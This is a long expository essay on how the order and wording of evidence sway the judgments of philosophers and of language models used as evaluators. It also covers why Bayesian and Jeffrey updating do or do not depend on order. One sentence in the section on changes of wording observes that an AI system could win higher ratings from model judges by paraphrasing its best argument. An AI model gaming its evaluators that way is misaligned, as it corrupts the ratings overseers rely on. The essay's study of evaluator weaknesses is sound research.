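The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the Doctrine of the Double Effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect of bringing it about. This would explain why Push is worse than Switch. At the end of the survey, participants said whether they accepted a version of the doctrine. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

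The difference was larger when a second pair of cases, about whether bad luck makes a careless act more blameworthy, was also ordered to favour the same kind of answer. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to treat the cases in each pair differently, 70% of philosophers accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders were reversed. For philosophers with doctorates and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Non-philosophers' views on the doctrine did not follow the order of the cases in this way. Schwitzgebel interprets this as philosophers choosing principles to justify judgments that the order had already influenced. If so, their skill at connecting cases with principles spread the order effect from their judgments about cases to the principles they accepted.

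### Instructions to reflect

A 2015 follow-up study gave philosophers a better chance to resist these effects. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to reflect before answering, by considering arguments against their first reaction and thinking about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. This group also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. Their median response time for the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds in the other group.

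Everyone also answered two questions modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear accident. One question described the options by the number of people saved and the other by the number of deaths. On the first question, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The gap of 47 percentage points among philosophers was almost as large as the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, and the instruction to reflect did not reduce it. The effect was also no smaller among participants who said they were familiar with framing effects or had expertise on them.

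Answers to the second question, which had the opposite wording, were closer to an even split. Reading both wordings therefore narrowed the gap, but responses to each wording depended on which came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman take this as evidence against Mandel's explanation, because people who read "200" as "at least 200" should do so in either order.

In the trolley cases, 45% of participants rated Push and Switch equally if Push came first and 24% if Switch did. In another version, the person fell through a trapdoor operated by a lever, so nobody had to push him. Participants rated this case and Switch equally 70% of the time if the trapdoor case came first and 46% if Switch did. Telling participants to reflect made them less likely overall to rate the two cases equally (39% against 54%), but there was no evidence that it reduced the influence of order. Philosophers showed a slight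 trend toward smaller order effects than other academics, but it was not statistically significant, and specialists in ethics showed a trend in the opposite direction.

The effect on principles did not replicate: 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, as did 62% of those who saw it second. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that most studies of this kind ask for a judgment after each case, so people give their first answer before they have seen everything and may learn something from one case that affects how they judge the next. The question about the doctrine was a better test of order because it came after everyone had seen all the cases. Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors also showed no significant order effect when they judged each side's evidence as a whole. However, only 66 philosophers in the 2015 study were in conditions close to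 those of the original and unfamiliar with the earlier research, too few to rule out an effect of the original size.

The evidence that order affects philosophers' judgments about individual cases is stronger. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, later research has confirmed this effect. Schwitzgebel himself has described the two studies as hardly decisive and called for other laboratories to replicate them.

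### How many judgments depend on the wording

McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on framing in moral judgment, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people choosing an option. But small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from the published literature. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22, which is closer to the difference between 45% and 55%. About 85% of the results from the separate-group experiments came from the disease problem and variations on it, so the average is weaker evidence about other moral questions.

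If the corrected estimate is right, many judgments may not depend on the wording. The philosopher Joshua May has similarly argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and by small amounts. An earlier meta-analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded that about 80% of the moral intuitions in such experiments do not change with the framing. McDonald and colleagues object that she calculated this from the difference between groups, which does not show how many individuals would change their minds.

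Suppose 60% of people approve of an action in one wording and 40% approve of it in another. At least 20% of people would then change their answer with the wording, but the share could be as high as 100%, if 60% approved only in the first wording and the other 40% only in the second. Few people probably move against the general trend, so the true share may be close to 20%. Giving both wordings to the same person doesn't fully reveal whether the wording changes her answer, because her first answer can influence her second. Researchers can avoid this with a language model by starting a new conversation for each wording.

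Some judgments seem more stable than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that order affects only judgments of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only immediately after a case in which they find the action unacceptable. The 2015 results roughly fit this pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher ratings meant morally worse, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while the average for Push only changed from 5.5 to 5.2.

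The informed-conclusion test could still work for stable judgments, if a developer could identify them. But even if only a minority of judgments are unstable, a conclusion that depends on several judgments may rest on an unstable one. If five judgments each have an independent 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is only 33%. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), a reply to May, argues that framing effects would be a problem for moral beliefs even if May's estimates were correct.

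### A minute of thought and ideal reflection

A minute or two of thought during an online survey is far from ideal reflection. A philosopher working on a moral problem may spend months on it, write out the arguments and hear objections from colleagues. She rarely has to judge several cases in quick succession with no wider question in mind. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys* defends the usual methods of moral philosophy against sceptics who rely on these experiments.

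Regina Rini has argued that a philosopher who has defended a view for years would remember it when answering a survey, so the order of the questions should make no difference to her. The order effects might then come from philosophers who had never reached a settled view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman checked this in 2015 by asking participants whether they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and those who said yes showed order effects just as large. Rini replied that people may not understand "stable" in the relevant sense, or may be reluctant to admit that their professional opinions are unstable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that some level of expertise would protect people, but they have found no evidence of it.

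The experiments count against a modest version of the defender's claim, that training, familiarity with the problem and a reminder to think carefully are enough to remove these effects. Defenders of an idealization procedure should say what else it needs to include. One possibility is to show people both wordings at once, which has reduced framing effects in other research.

However, the experiments don't show whether the differences would last, because participants gave all their answers in one session. Schwitzgebel worries that philosophers might lean one way on one occasion and the other way on the next. He doesn't claim that the order of two cases in a survey permanently changes anyone's views. A philosopher who wavers like this has not yet reached an endpoint, and further reflection might lead her to the same one whichever case she read first.

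Reflection might not remove the effect of framing, even if it makes someone consistent. Suppose someone chooses the certain option when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths, and then realises that the two problems are the same. She can become consistent by choosing the certain option in both cases or the gamble in both. The facts of the problem don't favour either correction, since an average of 200 people survive either way. If she tends to keep whichever answer she gave first, she will be consistent, but her conclusion will still depend on which wording she read first.

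## Order, anchoring and framing effects in language models

A language model can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give it the same evidence in many different orders and framings and compare the answers directly.

Models matter for the informed-conclusion test in two ways. Developers already use them as evaluators, so a model might rate the flood plan. Developers might also use them to simulate reflection. An evaluator can't realistically spend a year thinking about flood defences before she rates each plan, but a model could work through a large body of arguments in an afternoon and estimate what she would conclude. If the order of the arguments affected the model's conclusion, it could also affect that estimate.

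### How position matters when the whole text is available

A juror hears evidence over several days and may forget some of it, whereas a model has the whole prompt available when it answers. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. In each of a series of layers, a mechanism called attention updates a token's numbers using information from other tokens, with weights that add up to 1. In models that write from left to right, each update can use only the token itself and earlier tokens, a restriction known as causal masking.

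Suppose a prompt contains argument A, then argument B, then a request for a rating. The model can use both arguments when it produces the rating, but it processes A without access to B, and B with access to A. Swapping the arguments reverses this. Models also need information about position to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". This design allows the rating to change with the order of the arguments but doesn't require it to.

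A model's own earlier answers can also influence its later ones. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, asked models to predict the values of an unknown curve from a few known points. The models either predicted each value separately or listed all the values in one answer, where each prediction could depend on the ones before it. The values listed together were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the known points. A model that writes a score after every argument may resemble the mock jurors who judged item by item.

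### One piece of evidence in four positions

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured the effect of position by moving one item within an otherwise unchanged prompt. Each prompt stated a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity, and gave ten short reports of experiments. One report strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. The strong report came first, fourth, seventh or tenth. The model gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The experiment covered 768 hypotheses from three areas of biology.

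Igoe and colleagues measured the difference in decibans. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so one deciban raises a belief of 50% to about 56%. The table shows how much higher the model's belief was when the strong report came first than when it came later. The last column converts this into the effect on a belief that would otherwise be 50%.

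| Model | Effect of first position (decibans) | 95% interval | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
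| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

The researchers made the Ibis0 family of models by training Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to give accurate probabilities on this kind of question. The classifier version outputs a number directly instead of writing it in text. It had the best overall accuracy score of all the models but also the largest primacy effect, so a developer can't assume that an accurate evaluator is insensitive to order.

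When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the first-position effect fell by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. This removed most of Qwen3's primacy effect but turned Ibis0's small primacy effect into a slightly larger effect in the other direction. Reasoning therefore seems to shift influence toward later evidence, which reduces order dependence only in a model that starts with a large enough primacy effect.

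These effects are small, and the two leading commercial models showed no primacy. But the test was easy, because the neutral reports gave the model no reason to form an opposing view. Effects that cancel out can also produce an average near zero. In Ibis0 without reasoning, the last position raised the belief about as much as the first, so comparing only those two positions would have found no effect.

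In a second test, the researchers paired a supporting report with an equally strong opposing one, made by reversing its result, and checked whether the effect of the pair equalled the sum of the separate effects. They averaged over both orders, so the test measured how models combine evidence, not how they respond to sequence. The discrepancy was 7.54 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning and 2.87 with it, compared with 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Order could make no difference to a model that always changed its log-odds by a fixed amount for each item, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to doing that on these pairs.

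### The same observations in different sequences

Lei and Cooper also tested the effect of accumulating evidence by revealing the known points on a curve one at a time, from most to least informative, from least to most informative, or in random order. For comparison, they gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a statistical method that starts from an assumption about how smooth the curve is and calculates which curves remain likely. If that assumption is fixed, the same set of points always produces the same final result, regardless of their order.

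The Gaussian process grew steadily more certain, while the language models' confidence first fell and then recovered. Their confidence reached its minimum sooner when the informative data points came first. When uninformative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer in a guess they had hardly revised. Even after seeing every point, the models could reach different results from the same data depending on its order.

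The researchers also inserted a point that contradicted the others. The models recovered least when this point came late, because fewer points supporting the original curve followed it. This is a recency effect, although a reasonable judge who suspected that the curve had changed might also give weight to a late contradiction.

These experiments used models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, including GPT-4o, and did not ask for any reasoning before the answer, so the results are weak evidence about current models that reason at length. They do show that a model's answer can depend on the order of the observations even when the model is given all of them.

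*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested language models on 1,635 contested questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with an average of nine paragraphs from the web on each. The four main models were DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and a small Gemini 2.5 model. Naphade found that evidence at the beginning had more influence than evidence at the end. Asking the models to reason step by step changed the average probability of a "yes" by less than half a percentage point. This doesn't show that reasoning left the order effect unchanged, because the average could also stay about the same if reasoning raised the probability for some questions and lowered it for others.

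### When two answers swap places

Developers often ask a model which of two answers is better. One answer may have an advantage merely because it comes first or second. Researchers test for this *position bias* by swapping the answers and asking again.

A model by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, explains why close pairs should be more vulnerable. Let *θ* be the strength of the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and *β* its bias toward whichever answer comes first. The log-odds that the judge picks A are

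2*θ* + 2*β* if A comes first, and 2*θ* − 2*β* if B comes first.

If a judge always returns its more likely verdict, swapping the answers will change that verdict whenever the bias is larger than the preference. Suppose the bias *β* is 0.5. If the answers are close, with the preference *θ* at 0.2, the judge has an 80% chance of picking A when A comes first and a 35% chance when it comes second. If A is clearly better, with *θ* at 2, the chances are 99% and 95%.

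If a judge picks its verdicts at random according to these chances, its two verdicts would conflict 59% of the time for the close pair and 5% for the clear one. But even with no position bias, its verdicts on the close pair would conflict 48% of the time, because it has almost no preference. The rate of conflicting verdicts can therefore exaggerate position bias. The direction of the conflicts is more informative, because random changes favour neither position.

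Early measurements fit this pattern. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang et al., 2023) tested how often GPT-4 and ChatGPT, each judging pairs of answers to 80 questions, contradicted their own verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. GPT-4 did so for 46% of the questions when it compared answers from two fairly similar models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, but for only 5% when it compared Vicuna-13B with the weaker Alpaca-13B. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 83% and 53%. GPT-4, the better judge, was more consistent, and both judges were more consistent when one model was clearly stronger. Both judges are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

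Position bias persists, though. Zhang and colleagues detected a systematic effect of order when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of the same text. Newer benchmarks often allow for position bias without reporting its size. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, had models judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. On pairs of creative texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with human preferences 58% of the time. A pair whose verdict flips with the order can contribute at most one correct verdict out of two, so the verdict could have flipped on anywhere from none to 83% of the pairs.

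### Anchoring, and whether more reasoning removes it

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, adapted the wheel-of-fortune experiment to test anchoring in six small language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Most models' answers shifted toward the anchor, by amounts that varied widely.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 factual questions with numerical answers into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before each question, they added a sentence about a slot machine that showed a low or a high number. In the control version, a row of Xs replaced the number. They averaged over 20 random orders of the options to keep position bias from affecting the result.

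Low numbers lowered the models' estimates and high numbers raised them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the low anchor lowered the average estimate by 11% of the range of options and the high anchor raised it by 13%. In the version trained to follow instructions, the shifts grew to 14% and 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were about 4% in each direction, and instruction training increased one and reduced the other. These shifts are plain errors, as they were with the wheel of fortune. Owusu and colleagues also traced the anchor's influence through the models' internal connections and found that low and high anchors acted mostly through the same parts of the network.

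If anchoring comes from a hasty first answer, a model that reasons for longer should show less of it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Each scenario had a control version and a version with the biasing feature, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 numbered options. For a scale of *n* options, the bias score was

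*s* = *k*(*μ*<sub>*T*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*C*</sub>)/(*n* − 1)

where *μ*<sub>*T*</sub> and *μ*<sub>*C*</sub> are the average answers with and without the biasing feature, and *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction expected of people. A score of 0.1 on an 11-point scale is a shift of one point.

Kraishan's study made 12,350 requests to seven models from four families, with ten samples of each answer. It set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many tokens the models actually used. The limits had much less effect than one might expect.

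| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | cannot switch off | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | cannot switch off | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Kraishan therefore compared bias with how much reasoning the models did rather than with the limit. The overall size of the biases did not reliably fall in any model as reasoning increased. Reasoning models' average bias was 0.031 higher than that of similar models without reasoning, but the 95% interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference.

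Anchoring appeared in all seven models. The average score was 0.163, about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, and it did not reliably change with the amount of reasoning. Asking the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly in all five scenarios. Kraishan contrasts this with the failure of extra reasoning, but the average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

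The study is good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning do not eliminate anchoring in Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model whose reasoning length varied much with the limit. It is weaker evidence about longer reflection, because the other models' reasoning length varied little once reasoning was switched on, no condition averaged much more than 3,400 tokens, and only five scenarios tested anchoring. A model that spent hours on a question, looked up facts and checked its estimate by a second method might do better. Still, these models could see the irrelevant number throughout their reasoning and failed to discount it, so longer reflection would presumably need a step that makes the model question the number.

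### Drift and entrenchment

Reasoning might strengthen a model's first impression. If the model leans toward "yes" and then produces mostly reasons for "yes", it will become more confident without new evidence.

This possibility has a precise test. For a Bayesian, the expected value of tomorrow's belief is today's belief:

E[*b*<sub>later</sub> | *b*<sub>now</sub>] = *b*<sub>now</sub>

Someone who can predict that further thought will raise her confidence in a claim should raise it already. Zhonghao He and colleagues used this standard in *Martingale Score* (2025) to study models' reasoning about forecasts, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers. They found widespread violations, in which a model's current belief predicted the direction of its next change, a pattern they call belief entrenchment.

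Path dependence would persist if reasoning entrenched whichever view a model already leaned towards. Suppose a model's belief in a claim is 55% after reading two arguments in one order and 45% after reading them in the other, and each round of reasoning moves the belief a fifth further from 50%. After one round, the beliefs are 56% and 44%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 12, and more rounds would widen it further.

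By contrast, Igoe and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the influence of the first item. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could weigh the items more evenly as it reads them and then argue for the conclusion it has reached. The studies also used different measures, since Igoe and colleagues looked at the position of a piece of evidence and the other study looked at how beliefs change during reasoning.

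A model's stated beliefs can also shift over a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Jiayi Geng and colleagues reported that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. This shift is not necessarily path dependence, because the discussion may have contained new arguments. But a model that simulated a year of someone's reflection would accumulate a lot of text, most of it written by the model, and an early turn could affect everything after it.

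Larger models may change their answers less in response to evidence. Naphade reports that the evidence changed Llama-3.1-70B's answers about a tenth as much as DeepSeek-R1-8B's. However, his figures for these two models are close to the change in the average probability of "yes", so increases and decreases may have partly cancelled out. Llama-3.1-70B still reversed its answer on 12% of the questions.

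### Changes of wording

Kraishan's models were also sensitive to framing. Describing a choice in terms of gains or losses moved their answers by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction to the shift expected of people. This happened in all seven models, although again with only five scenarios. Kraishan suggests that training models to avoid familiar human biases may have led them to overcorrect, but did not test this explanation. These models would have been poor stand-ins for a human evaluator, since a change of wording that made her more favourable to the flood plan could make the models' answers less favourable.

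Some changes in wording should change a model's answer. In Jhang (2026), *Hearsay or Fact?*, models estimated the probability of a hypothesis about an everyday scene, then received a sentence that raised or lowered that probability. The sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The formal tests covered 15 model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and used up to 240 scenes.

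All 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The reported wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them, with no clear reduction in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen3.5 model.

A smaller response to hearsay is sensible, because the speaker might be wrong. Suppose a report bears on the hypothesis *H* only through the claim *U* that it passes on. If the probability of *U* is *u* before the report and *r* after it, the report should change the probability of *H* by

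(*r* − *u*) × [P(*H* | *U*) − P(*H* | not *U*)]

Learning *U* for certain means that *r* is 1. If a report leaves some doubt, *r* is lower and the change is smaller. But the change should reverse direction only if *r* is below *u*, meaning that hearing someone assert *U* makes *U* less likely to be true. Jhang found that the reported wording made such reversals more common in several configurations. These reversals look like errors, because the phrase "someone said" gives no reason to think the speaker is wrong more often than not. It is harder to say whether the reductions that stopped short of a reversal were the right size, since the data record only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate.

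Repetition is a clearer case, because a paraphrase adds no new evidence. Naphade gave models either several documents against their initial answer or several paraphrases of one such document. The distinct documents reversed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and the paraphrases did so in 70% to 77%. An AI system could therefore get a higher rating from these models by rewording its best argument than by finding another.

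### Is order dependence unavoidable?

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) claim to prove that primacy and anchoring are mathematically unavoidable in models that process text from left to right. If they are right, no amount of training could make such a model's conclusions depend on the evidence alone.

The argument has three premises:

1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives positive weight to an earlier one.
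2. No token can draw on later tokens.
3. The model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens.

Standard left-to-right transformers satisfy the first two premises. Wu and colleagues infer that earlier tokens always receive more total attention, because more tokens come after them. They argue that if reversing a prompt never changed the output, the output would not depend on position, which would contradict the third premise. They conclude that reversal must change the output for at least one prompt.

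The theorem depends almost entirely on its third premise, that position affects the output, which is close to what the theorem is meant to prove. The premise is true of real models, since they have to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". But a model can use the order of words within each argument and still ignore the order of the arguments, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. It also defines primacy bias as any difference between a prompt and its reversal, so a model that gave extra weight to the last item would count as having a primacy bias.

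The claim about total attention is false as stated. If there are three tokens, and each of the first two attends only to itself while the third attends only to the second, the first two premises hold, but the second token receives a total weight of 2 and the first only 1. The proof assumes that later tokens give equal weight to two earlier positions, which the premises don't guarantee. Attention is also an imperfect guide to influence, because later layers may not use what a token has drawn from another.

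The theorem about anchoring has a similar gap. According to the theorem, if a model attends to an anchor, its answer must carry information about that anchor. Wu and colleagues give a rough estimate of the minimum for a typical model, 3.2 nats (a unit of information). This cannot be right for their own experiments, which used one low and one high anchor for each question. The answer could reveal only which of the two anchors was used, which is at most 0.69 nats of information.

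Their last theorem concerns how much computation it takes to remove order effects. Averaging a model's answers over every order of *n* items takes *n*! runs, which is impractical for long lists, but not every method needs so many. Sorting the items alphabetically before the model sees them makes their original order irrelevant in a single run, although there is no special reason to prefer alphabetical order.

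Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, and found that an anchor had more influence the earlier it appeared in an eight-sentence passage. This supports primacy in models that were already about two years old when the paper appeared. They report that an experiment on people also confirmed their theory, with an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But the means and standard deviations they give imply an effect of about 0.79, well above that range.

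Results from newer models suggest that primacy is not a general law. In the experiment by Igoe and colleagues, the first position gave no detectable advantage in GPT-5.6 Sol and a slight disadvantage in Claude Opus 5, and training or reasoning changed the size of the effect in models based on Qwen3. Left-to-right processing makes order effects possible and perhaps hard to remove completely, but their size and direction seem to depend on how a model is trained and how it is asked for an answer.

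## When the order of evidence makes no difference to a rational belief

The order of evidence affects people's judgments and language models' answers, but it makes no difference under the standard rule for revising probabilities. A defender of the informed-conclusion test could therefore say that a fully informed evaluator would follow this rule, and that order effects only show how far real evaluators fall short of doing so. This reply is good for some kinds of evidence, but for others it is unclear how to apply the rule, or two people can apply it correctly and still disagree.

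### Why conditioning gives the same result in any order

The rule is *conditioning*. Someone who learns *E* for certain takes, as her new probability for any hypothesis *H*, her old probability of *H* given *E*:

*p*<sub>*E*</sub>(*H*) = *p*(*H* | *E*) = *p*(*HE*)/*p*(*E*)

Here *HE* means that *H* and *E* are both true. If she then learns *F*, she applies the rule again to her new probabilities:

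*p*<sub>*E*</sub>(*H* | *F*) = *p*<sub>*E*</sub>(*HF*)/*p*<sub>*E*</sub>(*F*) = [*p*(*HEF*)/*p*(*E*)]/[*p*(*EF*)/*p*(*E*)] = *p*(*HEF*)/*p*(*EF*)

Learning *F* first leads to the same final expression, because *EF* and *FE* are the same proposition. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring items can turn any order of a longer list into any other, so the result holds for any number of items. Conditioning is therefore a form of *commutative updating*, which means it gives the same result whatever the order of the inputs.

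The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The *likelihood ratio* of an item of evidence is how many times more probable the item is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Learning the item multiplies the odds by that ratio. Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that a flood wall will hold, then learns three independent facts with likelihood ratios of 4, 1/2 and 3. The final odds are 4 × 1/2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 6/7.

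| Order of the ratios | After one item | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1/2, 3 | 80% | 67% | 86% |
| 4, 3, 1/2 | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 1/2, 4, 3 | 33% | 67% | 86% |
| 1/2, 3, 4 | 33% | 60% | 86% |
| 3, 4, 1/2 | 75% | 92% | 86% |
| 3, 1/2, 4 | 75% | 60% | 86% |

The same item changes her belief by different amounts depending on where it comes in the order. The first fact raises her probability by 30 points if it comes first and by 26 if it comes last. These differences cancel out, so she reaches the same final belief in either order. In Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, an item's effect also depends on the current belief, but the differences don't cancel out, so different orders lead to different final beliefs.

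The proof also holds when the items of evidence are not independent. Suppose two inspectors each report that the wall is sound. On its own, the first report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the second a ratio of 3. But the inspectors shared an instrument, so each report adds less for someone who already has the other. If the second report has a ratio of only 1.5 after the first, then the first must have a ratio of 2 after the second, because the combined ratio is 6 in either order (4 × 1.5 = 3 × 2 = 6).

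An evaluator who overlooks the shared instrument will multiply 4 by 3 and get odds of 12 in either order, so a judgment can be wrong even when order doesn't affect it. If she notices the instrument in only one order, she will show an order effect even though she multiplies correctly both times. Something similar may have happened to Qiao and Lagnado's mock jurors, who stayed close to Bayes' rule while the order of the evidence seemed to change how they rated it.

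### Evidence that leaves some doubt

Conditioning assumes that the evaluator becomes certain of each item. A blurred photograph of the riverbank may only make her more confident that the ground is firm. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. If experience changes the probability of *E* from *p*(*E*) to *q*(*E*), and does not change how probable *H* is given *E* or given its negation, the new probability of *H* is

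*q*(*H*) = *p*(*H* | *E*)*q*(*E*) + *p*(*H* | not *E*)*q*(not *E*)

Let *E* be the proposition that the ground is firm and *H* the proposition that the wall will hold. The probability of *H* is 0.9 if *E* is true and 0.2 if it is false. If one experience sets the probability of *E* to 0.8 and the next sets it to 0.3, the evaluator ends with a probability of 0.3 for *E* and 0.41 for *H*. In the reverse order, she ends with 0.8 and 0.76. The second input overwrites the first, which looks like an extreme recency effect in a rule for rational belief.

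The standard reply is that the two sequences contain different evidence. Wagner reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A probability of 0.3 after the second experience reflects everything the evaluator has learned, including from the first. Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that we isolate an experience's contribution by looking at the factor by which it multiplies the odds.

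If the evaluator starts at even odds on firm ground, an experience that would raise her probability to 0.8 on its own multiplies her odds by 4, and one that would lower it to 0.3 on its own multiplies them by 3/7. In either order, the two experiences give odds of 12/7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. In the original sequence, the second experience lowered her probability from 0.8 to 0.3, which takes much stronger evidence, with a factor of 3/28. If that stronger experience had come first, her probability would have dropped to about 10% and then risen to 30%, the same endpoint as before.

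Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, concludes that the worry about order comes from using identical final probabilities to represent identical learning, when identical factors should represent it. If the factors are the same in both orders, Jeffrey's updates always commute, and under mild conditions they commute only then. The factors must multiply odds. Jeffrey once tried multiplying probabilities instead, but this can give a probability above 1, as when 0.6 is doubled, and in his own example the probabilities halfway along one path added up to 441/437 instead of 1.

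Other people's opinions raise the same issue. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider someone who reads two newspaper columnists and argue that it shouldn't matter which she reads first. Suppose she is 40% confident in a claim and moves halfway toward each columnist's confidence in turn. If the first columnist is at 80% and the second at 20%, she moves to 60% and then back to 40%. In the reverse order, she moves to 30% and then to 55%. Multiplying her odds by each columnist's odds would leave her at 40% either way. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, argues that compromise between equally qualified people, as usually understood, depends on order for a similar reason.

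### Is it a defect in Jeffrey's rule?

In *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, Marc Lange (2000) argues that non-commutativity does not make the rule defective, because reversing the probabilities does not reverse the experiences behind them. Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, illustrates the point with a jellybean in dim light. One glance raises the probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.9. If those numbers were reversed, the first glance would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second would lower it to 0.8. The second glance would then be evidence against redness, although both original glances were evidence for it.

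Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies that if what matters is the order of experiences, as this defence holds, then probabilities are the wrong kind of input for Jeffrey's rule. The rule specifies what the evaluator should do once a glance has given her a new probability, but not which probability the glance should give her.

Field's factors might fill this gap if each experience always had the same factor. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating an experience would then lead to certainty. If each glance multiplied the odds by 4, five glances would turn even odds into odds of 1,024 to 1, although someone who keeps looking at the same bean in the same light learns almost nothing after the first glance. Wagner answers that Field's method doesn't require the factor to belong to the physical stimulus. The factor can instead represent what the person learns,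 so that a repeated glance has a factor close to 1, but it then depends on what she already knows.

Weisberg thinks this dependence leads to a dilemma. Suppose a glance raises an observer's probability that a bean is red from 0.1 to 0.9, multiplying the odds by a factor of 81. If she then notices that the lamps are tinted red, she should go back to 0.1. If she notices the lamps first, the glance should leave her at 0.1, so its factor should be 1. But commutativity requires the same factor in both orders. We apparently have to give up either commutativity or *holism*, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs.

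He traces the problem to the assumption in Jeffrey's rule that an experience leaves probabilities conditional on *E* unchanged. Before the glance, the colour of the lamps has no bearing on the colour of the bean. The rule preserves this independence, so learning about the lamps afterwards can't lower the probability.

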